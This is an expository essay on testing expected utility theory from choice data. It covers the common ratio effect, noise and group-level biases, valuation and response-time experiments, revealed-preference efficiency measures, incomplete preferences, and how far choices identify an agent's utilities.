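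Passing the weak test in the common ratio problem doesn't prove linearity either. Suppose an agent follows Luce's rule, choosing each lottery with probability proportional to its expected utility. With u(3,000) = 0.9, it picks the certain 3,000 over the 70% chance of 4,000 with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56%. Dividing the winning probabilities by four doesn't change this frequency, because the factor cancels. But if we instead replace each option with a 25% chance of that option and a 75% chance of 4,000, the expected utilities are 0.975 and 0.925, and the frequency falls to 51%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that linearity fails whenever choice frequencies depend only on the two expected utilities and vary with their size. This result doesn't cover a constant error rate, which depends only on which option is better.

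The strong test treats the majority choice as a preference, which can be a mistake for a random expected utility agent. Suppose the agent draws one of three utility functions with equal probability, and these rank three prizes, from best to worst, as x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. It then picks x over y two-thirds of the time, and does the same for y over z and z over x. The majority choices form a cycle, even though the preferences from each draw satisfy all four axioms.

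A bigger problem arises when each person chooses only once and the experimenter looks at the group's majority choice. Suppose that 60% of people value 3,000 at 0.9 and the other 40% value it at 0.3, and that everyone has independent noise with a precision of 30. In the original common ratio problem, 57% of the group choose B over A, but only 42% choose D over C. The group fails the strong test even though each person passes it. The 40% strongly prefer A to B, so they still mostly choose C over D. The 60% prefer B to A less strongly, so many of them choose C by mistake in the second menu.

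In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues argue that this makes most of the existing evidence hard to interpret. In the 2022 version of their appendix, they work out which group frequencies are possible if everyone has expected utility preferences and chooses their preferred option at least half the time. If more than half the group chooses B, the share choosing D can be up to 50 percentage points lower than the share choosing B. If everyone also makes at least as many mistakes in the second menu as in the first, the share choosing D must be at least half the share choosing B.

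### What people choose

Kahneman and Tversky gave people the common ratio problem in 1979. In their results, 80% chose B over A and 65% chose C over D, so 35% chose D. (Chambers and Echenique give 82% and 83%, which appear to belong to a different problem in the same article.) The results fail both tests. However, noise in a mixed group could bring the share choosing D as low as 30%. If everyone makes at least as many mistakes in the second menu as in the first, noise could bring it down only to 40%, but with 95 respondents, a shortfall of five points could easily be due to chance.

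The effect has been a standard finding since then, but not every design shows it. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) reanalysed 143 designs from 39 articles, with 14,909 pairs of choices. They found the effect in 59% of designs, no effect in 30% and the reverse effect in 10%. These are results of the weak test, because the statistic they used compares the two conflicting patterns.

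Blavatskyy and colleagues found the effect more often when the common ratio was low, when the middle prize was close to the top prize, when the stakes were large but hypothetical, and when the experimenter stated the probabilities plainly instead of as frequencies or multi-stage lotteries. One experiment in their data shows how much the ratio and the presentation can matter. It gave 137 people the choice between a certain prize and an 80% chance of a larger one, and then multiplied both winning probabilities by one of four ratios:

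| Common ratio | Effect, plain probabilities | Reverse, plain probabilities | Effect, frequency format | Reverse, frequency format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 24 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 54 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 87 | 2 | 41 | 7 |

The table shows how many people chose each conflicting pattern. The increase as the ratio falls fits both explanations, since a lower ratio both narrows the gap in expected utility and moves the probabilities further from certainty. The effect of the format is harder to attribute to preferences over lotteries, because both formats use the same lotteries.

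Independent noise can't explain every result in these data. In one design, people chose between 30 dollars for certain and a 75% chance of 40 dollars. Of 93 participants, 72% took the certain option, but 87% took the safer lottery when both probabilities were divided by three. If everyone had the same preferences, independent noise would have moved the share choosing the safer option towards 50%. This is not a violation under the strong test, because the majority chose the safer option both times.

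On the strong test, Echenique and Tserenjigmid find the common ratio effect in 41% of the 143 designs and the reverse effect in 7%. On average, 67% of participants chose the certain option from the first menu and 48% chose the safer lottery from the second. The effect therefore appears about six times as often as its reverse, even without the weak test's bias in its favour. But most of these results are group majorities, so the mixed-group explanation still applies.

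### Asking for valuations instead

McGranaghan and colleagues try to solve the problem by asking people to name amounts of money instead of making choices. People name the certain sum m₁ that is as good to them as A, an 80% chance of 4,000. They also name the prize m₂ such that a 25% chance of winning it is as good to them as C, a 20% chance of 4,000. An expected utility maximiser has u(m₁) = 0.8 and 0.25u(m₂) = 0.2, so the two answers are equal. For the rank-dependent agent from earlier, which distorts probabilities, m₁ is about 2,070 and m₂ about 3,040. It prefers B to A because 3,000 is more than 2,070, and C to D because 3,000 is less than 3,040.

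Noise in choices pulls frequencies towards 50%, but noise in valuations can push the answers up or down. If the noise in valuations favours neither direction, the experimenter can compare the average answers (the mean test) or check whether m₂ exceeds m₁ for half the people (the sign test).

In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic preference for the common ratio pattern. The 2022 appendix gives sign tests for 15 combinations of winning probability and common ratio. For each combination, participants did one pair of valuations in which they adjusted the smaller prize, as above, and another in which they adjusted the larger one. Of the 30 comparisons, 5 showed a significant common ratio effect, 11 a significant reverse effect and 14 neither. The effect appeared in both kinds of valuation when the winning probability was 0.8 and the common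 ratio 0.2, the combination closest to Kahneman and Tversky's. Even then, m₂ exceeded m₁ by only 1.00 dollar on average, whereas prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model of distorted probabilities, predicted 7.84 dollars when its parameters were fitted to the participants' valuations of the first type of lottery.

The same participants also made ordinary choices. One menu offered 20 dollars for certain or an 80% chance of 30, and a second multiplied both winning probabilities by 0.4. Of the 67 people who saw these menus, 72% took the certain option from the first and 39% took the safer lottery from the second, a clear effect on both the weak and the strong test. But when all 303 participants assigned to that ratio gave valuations, 127 gave a higher m₂, 135 gave a higher m₁ and 41 gave equal answers. (The 67 who made the choices gave values of m₂ that were 1.45 dollars higher on average,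 so they may have leaned slightly towards the effect.)

### The dispute over bias, power and parameters

Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that the valuation tests are biased. The mean test depends on the shape of the utility function. Suppose u(x) = √(x/4,000), and each valuation has an error of 0.05 in expected utility, equally likely to be positive or negative. Without noise, m₁ and m₂ would both be 2,560. With noise, u(m₁) in the first valuation is 0.75 or 0.85, so m₁ is 2,250 or 2,890, with an average of 2,570. In the second, the error applies to 0.25u(m₂), so u(m₂) is 0.6 or 1, and m₂ is 1,440 or 4,000, with an average of 2,720, which is 150 more than the average of m₁.

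More generally, they prove that any two positive average valuations can come from an expected utility maximiser with some utility function and some noise of the kind McGranaghan and colleagues assume. The sign test can also give any result, depending on how the errors in the two valuations are correlated.

This makes the mean test unreliable, but it doesn't easily explain the missing effect. The 2022 appendix shows that with independent noise and a risk-averse agent, the mean test is biased *towards* finding the common ratio effect, as in the square-root example, so only a different kind of noise could hide a real effect. A better reason for caution is that people may value lotteries differently from how they choose between them. In Schneider and Shor (2016), *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, the most common pattern of choices shows the common ratio effect,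 while the most common pattern of prices maximises expected value.

The two sides also disagree about power, the chance that a test detects a violation when there is one. Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that if we allow as much noise as McGranaghan and colleagues do, almost no result could count against expected utility. They simulated an agent that follows prospect theory and chooses between 12 for certain and a 50% chance of 30, and then between a 20% chance of 12 and a 10% chance of 30. With the simulated noise, the agent picks the safer option about 60% of the time from the first menu and 31% from the second. In 10,000 samples of 100 choices from each menu, the strong test rejected expected utility 9,727 times and the looser criterion rejected it 3 times.

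The comparison is not quite fair, because the looser criterion is designed for a group of people whose preferences differ, and the simulation has a single agent. For a single agent, McGranaghan and colleagues' assumptions also require the strong test's condition, that the majority choice is the same in both menus. Both sides should therefore agree that the strong test works for one agent's repeated choices. For a group, the strong test assumes that people have similar preferences, and Echenique and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that group data are useful only to the extent that this is true.

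On the strong test, the common ratio effect and its reverse each appear in 10% of the 2024 choice experiments. Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out that even if people violate independence, the rate should be low when the experimenter tries a wide range of prizes and probabilities. They tested another agent that follows prospect theory on 3,645 combinations of two prizes, a winning probability and a common ratio. The agent showed the common ratio effect in only 383 of them, or 10.5%. In all 383, the certain prize was between 80% and 120% of the risky option's expected value. When the options are further apart in expected value, the agent chooses the better one from both menus even though it distorts the probabilities.

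This explains why the effect is rare in the 2024 data, but not why the reverse effect, which the simulated agent never showed, is equally common. Some of the effects in both directions may be due to chance, since each experiment had between about 60 and 100 participants, and the majority can easily change in a group split close to 50%.

The 2024 team has since tested a wider range of values with 2,102 new participants (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*). The average valuations show the common ratio effect near Kahneman and Tversky's values, a modest effect across much of the range, and none at the two highest common ratios. The choices show the same pattern. The researchers had used pilot data to pick menus for which the noise would cancel out on average. The two sides now agree that the effect exists near the classic values,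 and disagree mainly about how far it extends and how much noise adds to it.

In the same experiment, McGranaghan and colleagues found a different violation of independence: people were systematically drawn to mixtures of a certain amount and a lottery. For example, mixing 27 dollars for certain with a 90% chance of 35 dollars, nine to one, gives a 90% chance of 27 dollars, a 9% chance of 35 and a 1% chance of nothing. An expected utility maximiser that prefers the certain 27 dollars to the 90% chance of 35 also prefers it to the mixture. A weak or absent common ratio effect therefore does not guarantee that independence holds.

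An agent may also vary its choices on purpose because it prefers a coin toss between two options to either option alone, and its choices could then look random. Such variation is a sign that the agent violates independence. In an experiment by Adeney, however, fewer than 15% of observations fitted a preference for mixing, while about 75% fitted ordinary noise.

### Repeated choices and response times

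The mixed-group problem disappears if each person makes each choice many times. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues did this with three common ratio problems. In one, the first choice was between 16 Swiss francs for certain and an 80% chance of 21, and the second was between a 25% chance of 16 and a 20% chance of 21. Averaged over the three problems, 84% of participants chose the certain option in most of their 11 repetitions of the first choice, but 58% chose the riskier lottery in most repetitions of the second.

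The option a person chooses more often may still not be the one they prefer if the noise is skewed. Suppose a person values x 0.1 more than y, but noise shifts the comparison by −0.2 nine times out of ten and by +1.8 otherwise. The noise averages zero, yet the person chooses y 90% of the time.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore recorded how long each choice took. People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. In the example, the rare choices of x would be quick, because x then leads by 1.9, and the choices of y would be slow, because y leads by only 0.1. Let P(x) be how often the person chooses x, and F(t | x) the share of those choices that take no longer than t. The data reveal a preference for x if, for every t,

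P(x)F(t | x) ≥ P(y)F(t | y).

In other words, the person chooses x at least as often as y within every time limit. In the example, the person chooses one option more often within short time limits and the other more often within long ones, so the method draws no conclusion. It also drew no conclusion about the second menu for a participant who chose the riskier lottery 6 times out of 11.

The method identified a preference in 89% of cases on average. The table includes only people whose preferences it could identify in both menus, and shows how many of them preferred the riskier option:

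| Problem | People | Riskier option, first menu | Riskier option, second menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 94 | 8.5% | 60.6% |
| II | 95 | 11.6% | 65.3% |
| III | 97 | 14.4% | 51.6% |

This is the strongest evidence that many people's preferences violate independence near the classic values, since it compares each person's preferences in the two menus and doesn't require noise to be symmetric. It still depends on people choosing faster when their preference is stronger. A certain payment is also easier to read than a lottery, so people may sometimes choose it quickly because it is simple. This could exaggerate how many people prefer the certain option, but it wouldn't explain why most of them prefer the riskier lottery in the second menu, where neither option is certain.

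The response times also cast doubt on the sign test for valuations. If the noise in choices were always symmetric, the response-time method would identify a preference every time. It failed to do so in 10.5% of cases in this dataset, and in between 23% and 43% of cases in three others. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that asymmetric noise may be why the sign test found no systematic effect. The strong test needs a weaker assumption than symmetry, but asymmetric noise can also make its result wrong, as in the example where the person usually chooses the worse option.

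### Violations as mistakes

A stable violation of independence may still be a mistake by the person's own standards. Repeating the choice won't reveal this, because someone who misunderstands a lottery may misunderstand it the same way every time. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested for such mistakes in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They gave subjects an incentive to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, and then had them choose between lotteries. Subjects whose choices conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed could reconsider. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms and revised their choices to fit them.

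These subjects' first choices are a poor guide to what they want on reflection, though they may still be the best guide to what they will do when nobody points out the conflict. The revisions don't show that the axioms are correct. People may find a rule appealing in general terms without seeing what it requires in a particular case. They may also think the experimenter expects them to be consistent.

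It is also unclear which choices to count as mistakes. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compare three ways to identify them in experiments on risky choice. The first is to look for specific misconceptions about the options, and the second is to ask people how confident they are in their choices. The third is to check whether the same pattern of behaviour appears in a related task where it is objectively wrong. For example, if people undervalue a guaranteed payment when its description is as complicated as a lottery's, their valuations of lotteries may contain the same error. The three methods identify different choices as mistakes and have conflicting implications for which attitudes to risk are genuine preferences.

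## What can a finite record of choices between lotteries show?

A finite record of choices can refute transitivity and independence, but not continuity. It provides little evidence about completeness if the agent always has to pick something. When a record passes every test, some expected utility maximiser could have made the same choices. How much we learn about the agent from this depends on which menus it faced.

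### The linear test

The exact test treats each choice as a strict preference. (For an agent that chooses at random, the observer can use whichever option it picks most often, with the reservations that apply to majority choices.) If an agent chooses p over q and maximises the expected value of u, then

Σ [p(c) − q(c)]u(c) > 0,

where the sum runs over all outcomes c. The observer knows the probabilities and is looking for the utilities, so each choice gives a linear inequality in the unknown numbers u(c).

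A theorem of the alternative, a standard type of result about linear inequalities, tells us when all the inequalities have a common solution. Let pᵢ be the lottery the agent chose from menu i and qᵢ the one it rejected. Either some utility function fits every choice, or there are weights wᵢ ≥ 0, at least one of them positive, such that

Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) = 0.

Both can't be true at once. Peter Fishburn applied theorems of this kind to expected utility in *Separation theorems and expected utilities* (1975).

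Suppose an agent chooses B over A and C over D in the common ratio problem. The chosen and rejected lotteries differ as follows.

| | Nothing | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B − A | −0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| C − D | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.2 |

Adding a quarter of the top row to the bottom row gives zero in every column. So 0.25(B − A) + (C − D) = 0, and no utility function fits the choices.

To see why, suppose the agent makes both choices and the experimenter then pays out one of them at random, the choice between A and B with probability 0.2 and the choice between C and D with probability 0.8. These probabilities are in the same proportion as the weights 0.25 and 1. Choosing B and C gives the agent a 64% chance of nothing, a 20% chance of 3,000 and a 16% chance of 4,000. Choosing A and D gives it the same chances. If B had a higher expected utility than A, and C a higher one than D, this lottery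 would have a higher expected utility than itself, which is impossible.

The converse has a geometric explanation. With three prizes, we can draw each difference pᵢ − qᵢ as an arrow from the origin in a plane. If no weights make the arrows cancel out, they all lie strictly on one side of some line through the origin. The direction at right angles to that line gives the utilities.

A contradiction may take more than two choices. Add a prize of 1,000, and suppose the agent chooses

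- 1,000 for certain over a 40% chance of 4,000
- a 60% chance of 4,000 over 3,000 for certain
- a 50% chance of 3,000 over a lottery with a 50% chance of 1,000 and a 10% chance of 4,000.

If winning nothing has utility 0 and winning 4,000 has utility 1, these choices require u(1,000) > 0.4, u(3,000) < 0.6 and u(3,000) − u(1,000) > 0.2. Any two of these conditions can hold together, but not all three. (The weights are 1, 1 and 2.) An experimenter who looked only for common ratio reversals would miss the violation.

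A computer can run the test on long records by linear programming. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) uses this method to find which rankings of a finite set of lotteries fit some utility function, because an agent with random expected utility can draw only those rankings.

A linear program can also find the smallest tolerance ε with which a near-maximiser could have made the choices. For B over A and C over D, this tolerance is zero, because an agent with u(3,000) = 0.8 is indifferent in both menus and may pick either option. The choices therefore refute expected utility only if the agent wasn't indifferent, which the experimenter can check by changing the odds a little. Suppose the agent still takes B when A offers an 82% chance of 4,000, and still takes C when C offers only a 19% chance. Even with indifference allowed, u(3,000) would have to be at least 0.82 and at most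 0.76, so the smallest tolerance rises to 0.012.

### Which axioms a record can refute

If the agent chooses soup over salad, salad over pasta and pasta over soup, its choices form a cycle and violate transitivity. The linear test detects the cycle because the three differences add up to zero. An observer who wants to test only transitivity can look for cycles and ignore the probabilities. The choices of B and C pass that weaker test because no lottery appears in both menus.

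If a record fails the linear test, the agent's choices violate transitivity or independence. Suppose some weights make the differences between chosen and rejected lotteries cancel. Then mixing the rejected lotteries in proportion to those weights gives the same lottery as mixing the chosen ones. Replacing the rejected lotteries one at a time with the ones the agent chose instead turns the first mixture into the second. By independence, the agent prefers each new mixture to the one before it, so by transitivity it prefers the last mixture to the first. It would therefore have to prefer a lottery to itself.

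This argument uses neither completeness nor continuity. So if a finite record of strict choices is compatible with transitivity and independence, no such weights exist, and some utility function fits the record. The record is then compatible with all four axioms.

A person who would refuse any risk of death, however tiny, to get 10 pounds instead of 5 violates continuity. Suppose she always picks the lottery with the lower chance of death, and compares expected money only when those chances are equal. Such preferences are called lexicographic, because they rank lotteries the way a dictionary ranks words, by the first letter that differs. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, which shows that any agent that satisfies the other three axioms ranks lotteries by a list of expected utilities in order of priority.

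Any finite record of her choices has a smallest nonzero difference in the chance of death between two lotteries on the same menu. Suppose it is one in a million, and 10 pounds has a utility of 1, 5 pounds 0.5, nothing 0 and death −2,000,000. Any difference in the chance of death in the record then changes expected utility by at least 2, while differences in the chances of winning money can change it by at most 1. This ordinary utility function therefore predicts every choice in the record. It might predict the wrong choice from a new menu with a smaller difference in the chance of death, but a low enough utility for death would fit the extended record.

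A single choice can, however, show that she does not give avoiding death absolute priority over money, if she accepts a one-in-a-billion risk of death for an extra 5 pounds. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* proposes lexicographic preferences for machines that must put safety first. Tests could show that such a machine trades safety for reward, but no finite number of tests could distinguish absolute priority from a very large weight on safety.

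### Incomplete preferences

A forced choice hides incompleteness, as it does for the judge who can't rank justice against mercy.

A better test is to improve one of the options slightly. Suppose a woman who owns a Fabergé egg wouldn't swap it for her long-lost wedding album, but if she had the album, she wouldn't swap it for the egg. If she is indifferent, she should swap the egg for the album plus a dollar, because that is better than the album alone, and therefore better than the egg. If she refuses, and would also refuse to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar, she may have what philosophers call a preferential gap. This means she finds neither option at least as good as the other, which violates completeness.

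If we read her refusals as strict preferences, we find a cycle instead. She prefers the egg to the album plus a dollar, the album plus a dollar to the album, the album to the egg plus a dollar, and the egg plus a dollar to the egg. Her choices conflict with the axioms taken together, but they don't show whether she violates transitivity or completeness.

Other possible explanations are that she dislikes swapping or can't notice a dollar. We can test the second by offering her a choice between the egg and the egg plus a dollar. If she takes the dollar, she isn't simply insensitive to small sums. Noise is harder to rule out. Savage's boy always takes a better bicycle over an ordinary one, but upgrading the bicycle only raises how often he takes it over the pony from 45% to 55%. With ten choices of each kind, an observer could easily miss the change and conclude that he has a gap.

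Some AI safety researchers have tried to defend completeness by arguing that an agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off by its own standards than another available strategy. Suppose an agent owns A, and A− is A with a dollar removed. The agent prefers A to A−, but doesn't rank B as better than, worse than or equal to either of them. It may swap A for B and then B for A−, losing a dollar for nothing.

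The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the agent need not make both swaps. It can follow the rule of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one it turned down earlier. After giving up A for B, it then refuses A− and keeps B.

Thornley argues that this rule never makes the agent act against its strict preferences, provided that they are transitive and the agent can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose it turns down A and later has to choose between B and C, where B is worse than A. Under the rule, it must take C. This would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then both would be worse than A, and an agent that looks ahead wouldn't have turned down A. Thornley also notes that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

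One reply is that avoiding dominated strategies is harder when the agent makes several separate decisions. Suppose the judge prefers one result to another only if it is better for both justice and mercy. In one case, a harsher sentence than usual would add 3 units of justice and remove 1 of mercy. In another, a lighter sentence would add 3 units of mercy and remove 1 of justice. Taken separately, neither is better or worse than the usual sentence. But together they add 2 units of each, so a judge who gives the usual sentence in both cases has followed a dominated strategy.

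The judge can avoid this by comparing entire policies. If there are finitely many deterministic policies and he can randomise among them, every undominated policy maximises some positively weighted sum of expected justice and expected mercy. So within a single decision problem, an agent that avoids dominated policies behaves like an expected utility maximiser, and an observer who sees only that problem can't tell that the agent's preferences are incomplete.

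The original argument still fails despite this reply, because the judge may use different weights in the next problem, and his preferences need not determine which weights he uses. Thornley is right that avoiding dominated strategies doesn't show that an agent's preferences are complete. They could still be complete for another reason, for example because the agent's designers trained it with a single numerical reward.

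### Measuring how far a record is from passing

Most long records fail an exact test, so economists measure how badly they fail. They often use experiments in which the subject divides a budget between two accounts and a fair coin decides which account pays out. Putting 40 in one account and 20 in the other means choosing a lottery that pays 40 or 20 with equal probability. Units in the two accounts have different prices, and one may cost twice as much as the other.

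When the subject chooses an allocation, she reveals that she likes it at least as much as any other she could have afforded, and more than any that would have left her with money to spare. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out cycles of these comparisons in which at least one is strict. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) presents Sydney Afriat's theorem that a record satisfies GARP exactly when it fits some utility function that increases with the amounts in the accounts.

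Afriat's efficiency index measures violations of GARP by shrinking the budgets. Suppose a subject with a budget of 100 makes two choices:

- at prices of 2 and 1, she puts 40 in account 1 and 20 in account 2
- at prices of 1 and 2, she puts 20 in account 1 and 40 in account 2.

In each case, the other allocation would have cost only 80, so her choices imply that each allocation is better than the other. The contradiction disappears if we cut the budgets to 80% when working out what she could have afforded. The index is therefore 0.8, out of a perfect score of 1.

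GARP does not use the probabilities. The first of these choices satisfies it on its own, since one choice can't contradict itself, but no expected utility maximiser who prefers more money would make it. Both accounts are equally likely to pay out, and the subject bought more units in the more expensive one. Her allocation is dominated, because she could have swapped the amounts to get the same lottery for 80 and spent the other 20 on more units.

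Houtman and Maks proposed counting choices instead. Their measure is the size of the largest subset of choices that fits the theory being tested, which can be utility maximisation in general or expected utility. It is easy to interpret, but it counts a slip between two nearly equal options the same as a gross mistake.

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2022), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, measure the distance from expected utility by how badly the subject would have to misjudge the odds. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the true probabilities of the two accounts, and let the subject use different probabilities μ₁ᵏ and μ₂ᵏ in each choice k. The measure e is the smallest number for which every choice maximises expected utility under a single risk-averse utility function, with

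1/(1 + e) ≤ (μ₁ᵏ/μ₂ᵏ)/(μ₁/μ₂) ≤ 1 + e.

With a fair coin, e = 1 means she may treat one side as up to twice as likely as the other. Echenique and colleagues prove that e is the same if, within the same bounds, she instead misperceives relative prices or her utility from each account varies at random.

For example, suppose a subject with a budget of 100 chooses 60 and 20 at prices of 1 and 2, and 37 and 21 at prices of 1 and 3. She satisfies GARP and always puts more in the cheaper account. But if she maximises expected utility with a smooth utility function u, the ratio of her marginal utilities must equal the ratio of the prices:

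u′(60)/u′(20) = 1/2 and u′(37)/u′(21) = 1/3.

For a risk-averse subject, marginal utility never rises with the amount. Then u′(37) is at least u′(60) and u′(21) is at most u′(20), so u′(37)/u′(21) can't be below 1/2. The smallest perturbation that removes the contradiction is e = √1.5 − 1, or about 0.22.

An expected utility maximiser who isn't risk-averse could make both of these choices, for example with a utility function that has suitable jumps at 20, 21, 37 and 60. To test expected utility without assuming risk aversion, Polisson, Quah and Renou developed a version of Afriat's index that shrinks budgets until the choices fit some expected utility function.

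| Measure | What it adjusts | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat's index | Size of the budgets | Utility maximisation |
| Houtman and Maks | Number of choices included | Either theory |
| e | Perceived odds or prices | Expected utility with risk aversion |
| Polisson, Quah and Renou | Size of the budgets | Expected utility |
| Smallest tolerance in the linear test | Expected utility lost per choice | Expected utility |

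### Three large experiments

Echenique and colleagues applied e to three online experiments that other researchers had run with large samples of the Dutch and American public. Each subject clicked on a line on the screen to divide each of 25 budgets between two accounts with equal chances of paying out.

| Experiment | Subjects | Afriat index of 1 | Median e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2014 | 1,182 | 270 | 2.73 |
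| United States, 2016 | 1,119 | 210 | 2.53 |
| United States, 2019 | 1,423 | 315 | 2.08 |

Of the 3,724 subjects, 795 satisfied GARP perfectly, but only five fitted risk-averse expected utility exactly. An e of 2.5 means that, in at least one choice, a subject would have to treat one side of a fair coin as 3.5 times as likely as the other, giving it a probability of 78%. Among the subjects with a perfect Afriat index, e varied about as much as in the whole sample.

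Part of the gap arises because e can be large even when an error is small. Suppose a very cautious subject cares only about the smaller of the two amounts and tries to make them equal. One account costs 4.59 times as much as the other, and she clicks on 20.1 in the expensive account and 19.9 in the cheap one. An exact split would have given her 20.06 in each, so she has lost less than 1%. But she has chosen the larger amount in the expensive account, and this alone requires an e of 3.59. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021), an earlier version of the study with a longer appendix, found that between 6% and 12% of subjects chose very nearly equal amounts in all 25 choices. These subjects had Afriat indices close to 1, but they included those with the highest e in each experiment.

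A subject with a high e can still come close to maximising expected utility, because e measures how much the odds would have to change, not how much the subject loses. Dropping each subject's one or two worst choices lowered e but didn't change its overall relationship with Afriat's index.

The assumption that subjects are risk averse explains little of the gap. About three-quarters of the subjects never put a whole budget in one account, and none did so every time, as a consistent risk-seeker would. The 2021 appendix also reports that between 84% and 93% of subjects with a perfect Afriat index chose a dominated allocation at least once, which no expected utility maximiser who prefers more money would do, whatever their attitude to risk. Some of these choices were probably misclicks near an equal split. But Polisson, Quah and Renou's index, which doesn't assume risk aversion and penalises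 small misclicks only lightly, had a median of 0.73 in the 2016 experiment, compared with 0.89 for the Afriat index.

Echenique and colleagues also asked whether misperceived prices could explain the failures. They assumed that each subject maximises expected utility but sees prices with random errors, small enough that she might not notice them. Under the assumptions least favourable to expected utility, they rejected it for 30%, 11% and 21% of subjects in the three experiments. These percentages depend heavily on how large an error they allowed. Failing to reject expected utility for the other subjects doesn't show that they maximise it.

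### Comparing a score with random choice

A score means little until we know what an agent that chooses at random would score on the same menus. In the common ratio problem, an agent that tosses a coin for each menu passes the linear test half the time, by picking either A and C or B and D.

Suppose we offer an agent a choice between 3,000 for certain and a chance of winning 4,000, and repeat the offer with ten different chances, from 50% to 95% in steps of five points. If we scale utility so that u(0) = 0 and u(4,000) = 1, an expected utility maximiser takes the certain 3,000 when the chance is below u(3,000) and the gamble when it is above. If the agent prefers more money to less, only 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns of choices fit a utility function, one for each place the switch could fall. An agent choosing at random would produce one of these patterns about 1% of the time, so a record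 that fits is fairly strong evidence against random choice.

An imperfect score is much weaker evidence. By Houtman and Maks's measure, a random chooser has an average of 7.1 choices out of 10 that fit some utility function:

| Choices that fit | Share of random choosers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 9 or more | 9% |
| 8 or more | 33% |
| 7 or more | 70% |

One in three random choosers would match an agent whose choices fit expected utility 80% of the time. They can score this high because the observer picks the utility function after seeing the choices.

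*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* compares the subjects in the three large experiments with 10,000 simulated subjects per experiment who chose at random from the same budgets. The real subjects had lower values of e overall, so their choices were closer to expected utility.

However, the comparison depends on what kind of random chooser we use. Echenique and colleagues later simulated subjects who choose at random but never pick a dominated allocation, and these had much lower values of e than the real subjects. So e mostly measured whether people put more money in the cheaper account. An agent could get a low e by following that rule alone, without balancing risks as expected utility requires.

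### What a pass establishes

If a record passes the linear test, some expected utility maximiser could have made these choices, but so could other agents. The rank-dependent agent from earlier, which distorts probabilities before averaging, is indifferent between 3,000 for certain and a 93.7% chance of 4,000. In the ten menus above, it takes the certain 3,000 when the chance of 4,000 is 90% or lower, and the gamble when it is 95%. Its record passes the test perfectly, as if u(3,000) were between 0.90 and 0.95. An expected utility maximiser with such a utility function would choose D over C, but this agent chooses C.

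The ten menus can detect a random chooser but not this agent, because one of the options is always certain. To detect its violation of independence, we also need menus that mix the same lotteries with a third one. The options must be close in value, because if one is much better, the agent picks it from both menus even though it distorts the probabilities. We should therefore judge a record by which violations its menus could have revealed, as well as by how rarely a random chooser would pass.

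More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) proves that, as choices accumulate, the expected utility preferences that fit them converge to a single preference. Choices from a small region of lotteries can be enough, since an expected utility maximiser's preferences there determine its preferences elsewhere. But this extrapolation assumes the agent also maximises expected utility outside the region. If the rank-dependent agent chose from more menus that offer 3,000 for certain, the estimate of u(3,000) would narrow to 0.937, but the prediction for C and D would still be wrong.

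## How much of an agent's utility function do its choices determine?

If an agent maximises expected utility and an observer can offer it any lottery, its choices determine its utility function as precisely as the observer likes, apart from the zero and unit of the scale. They determine much less if the observer can only watch the agent follow one policy in one environment. If the observer also doesn't know the agent's beliefs or what mistakes it makes, the same behaviour fits very different utility functions, and observing more behaviour of the same kind may not rule any of them out.

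### Intervals for utilities

Utility can be scaled so that the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. Suppose the agent chooses an outcome x over a 60% chance of the best outcome (and otherwise the worst), but chooses a 70% chance over x. If it maximises expected utility, u(x) is between 0.6 and 0.7. A choice between x and a 65% chance would halve this interval. Seven such choices, each testing the midpoint of the remaining interval, would narrow the initial range of 0 to 1 to an interval of length 1/128, or less than 0.01.

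For a near-maximiser with tolerance ε, the interval is wider by ε at each end. With ε = 0.05, the two choices show only that u(x) is between 0.55 and 0.75. More questions can close the gap between 60% and 70%, but the extra width of 2ε remains.

The observer also has to know the tolerance ε, and choices give only a lower bound for it. An agent that chooses x over a 70% chance, but chooses a 60% chance over x, must have a tolerance of at least 0.05. A perfectly consistent record doesn't show that the tolerance is zero, because an agent can make the same small mistake every time.

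If the agent makes random mistakes, the experimenter has to ask more questions. Suppose the agent follows softmax with β = 10. When the chance on offer is one percentage point away from u(x), the agent picks the better option only 52.5% of the time. The experimenter would have to repeat the question about 1,600 times for the difference from 50% to be twice its standard error.

An experimenter who knows the form of the noise can do much better. If this agent takes x over the 60% chance 62% of the time, the log-odds are 0.49. Dividing by β gives the difference in expected utility, which puts u(x) at about 0.65. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for comparisons between pieces of trajectories. With unlimited data, softmax comparisons determine the agent's rewards more completely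 than error-free ones, because their frequencies depend on the sizes of differences as well as their order. The paper warns that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. An experimenter who assumed softmax would infer the wrong utilities for the agent whose choice frequencies depend on the square root of expected utility.

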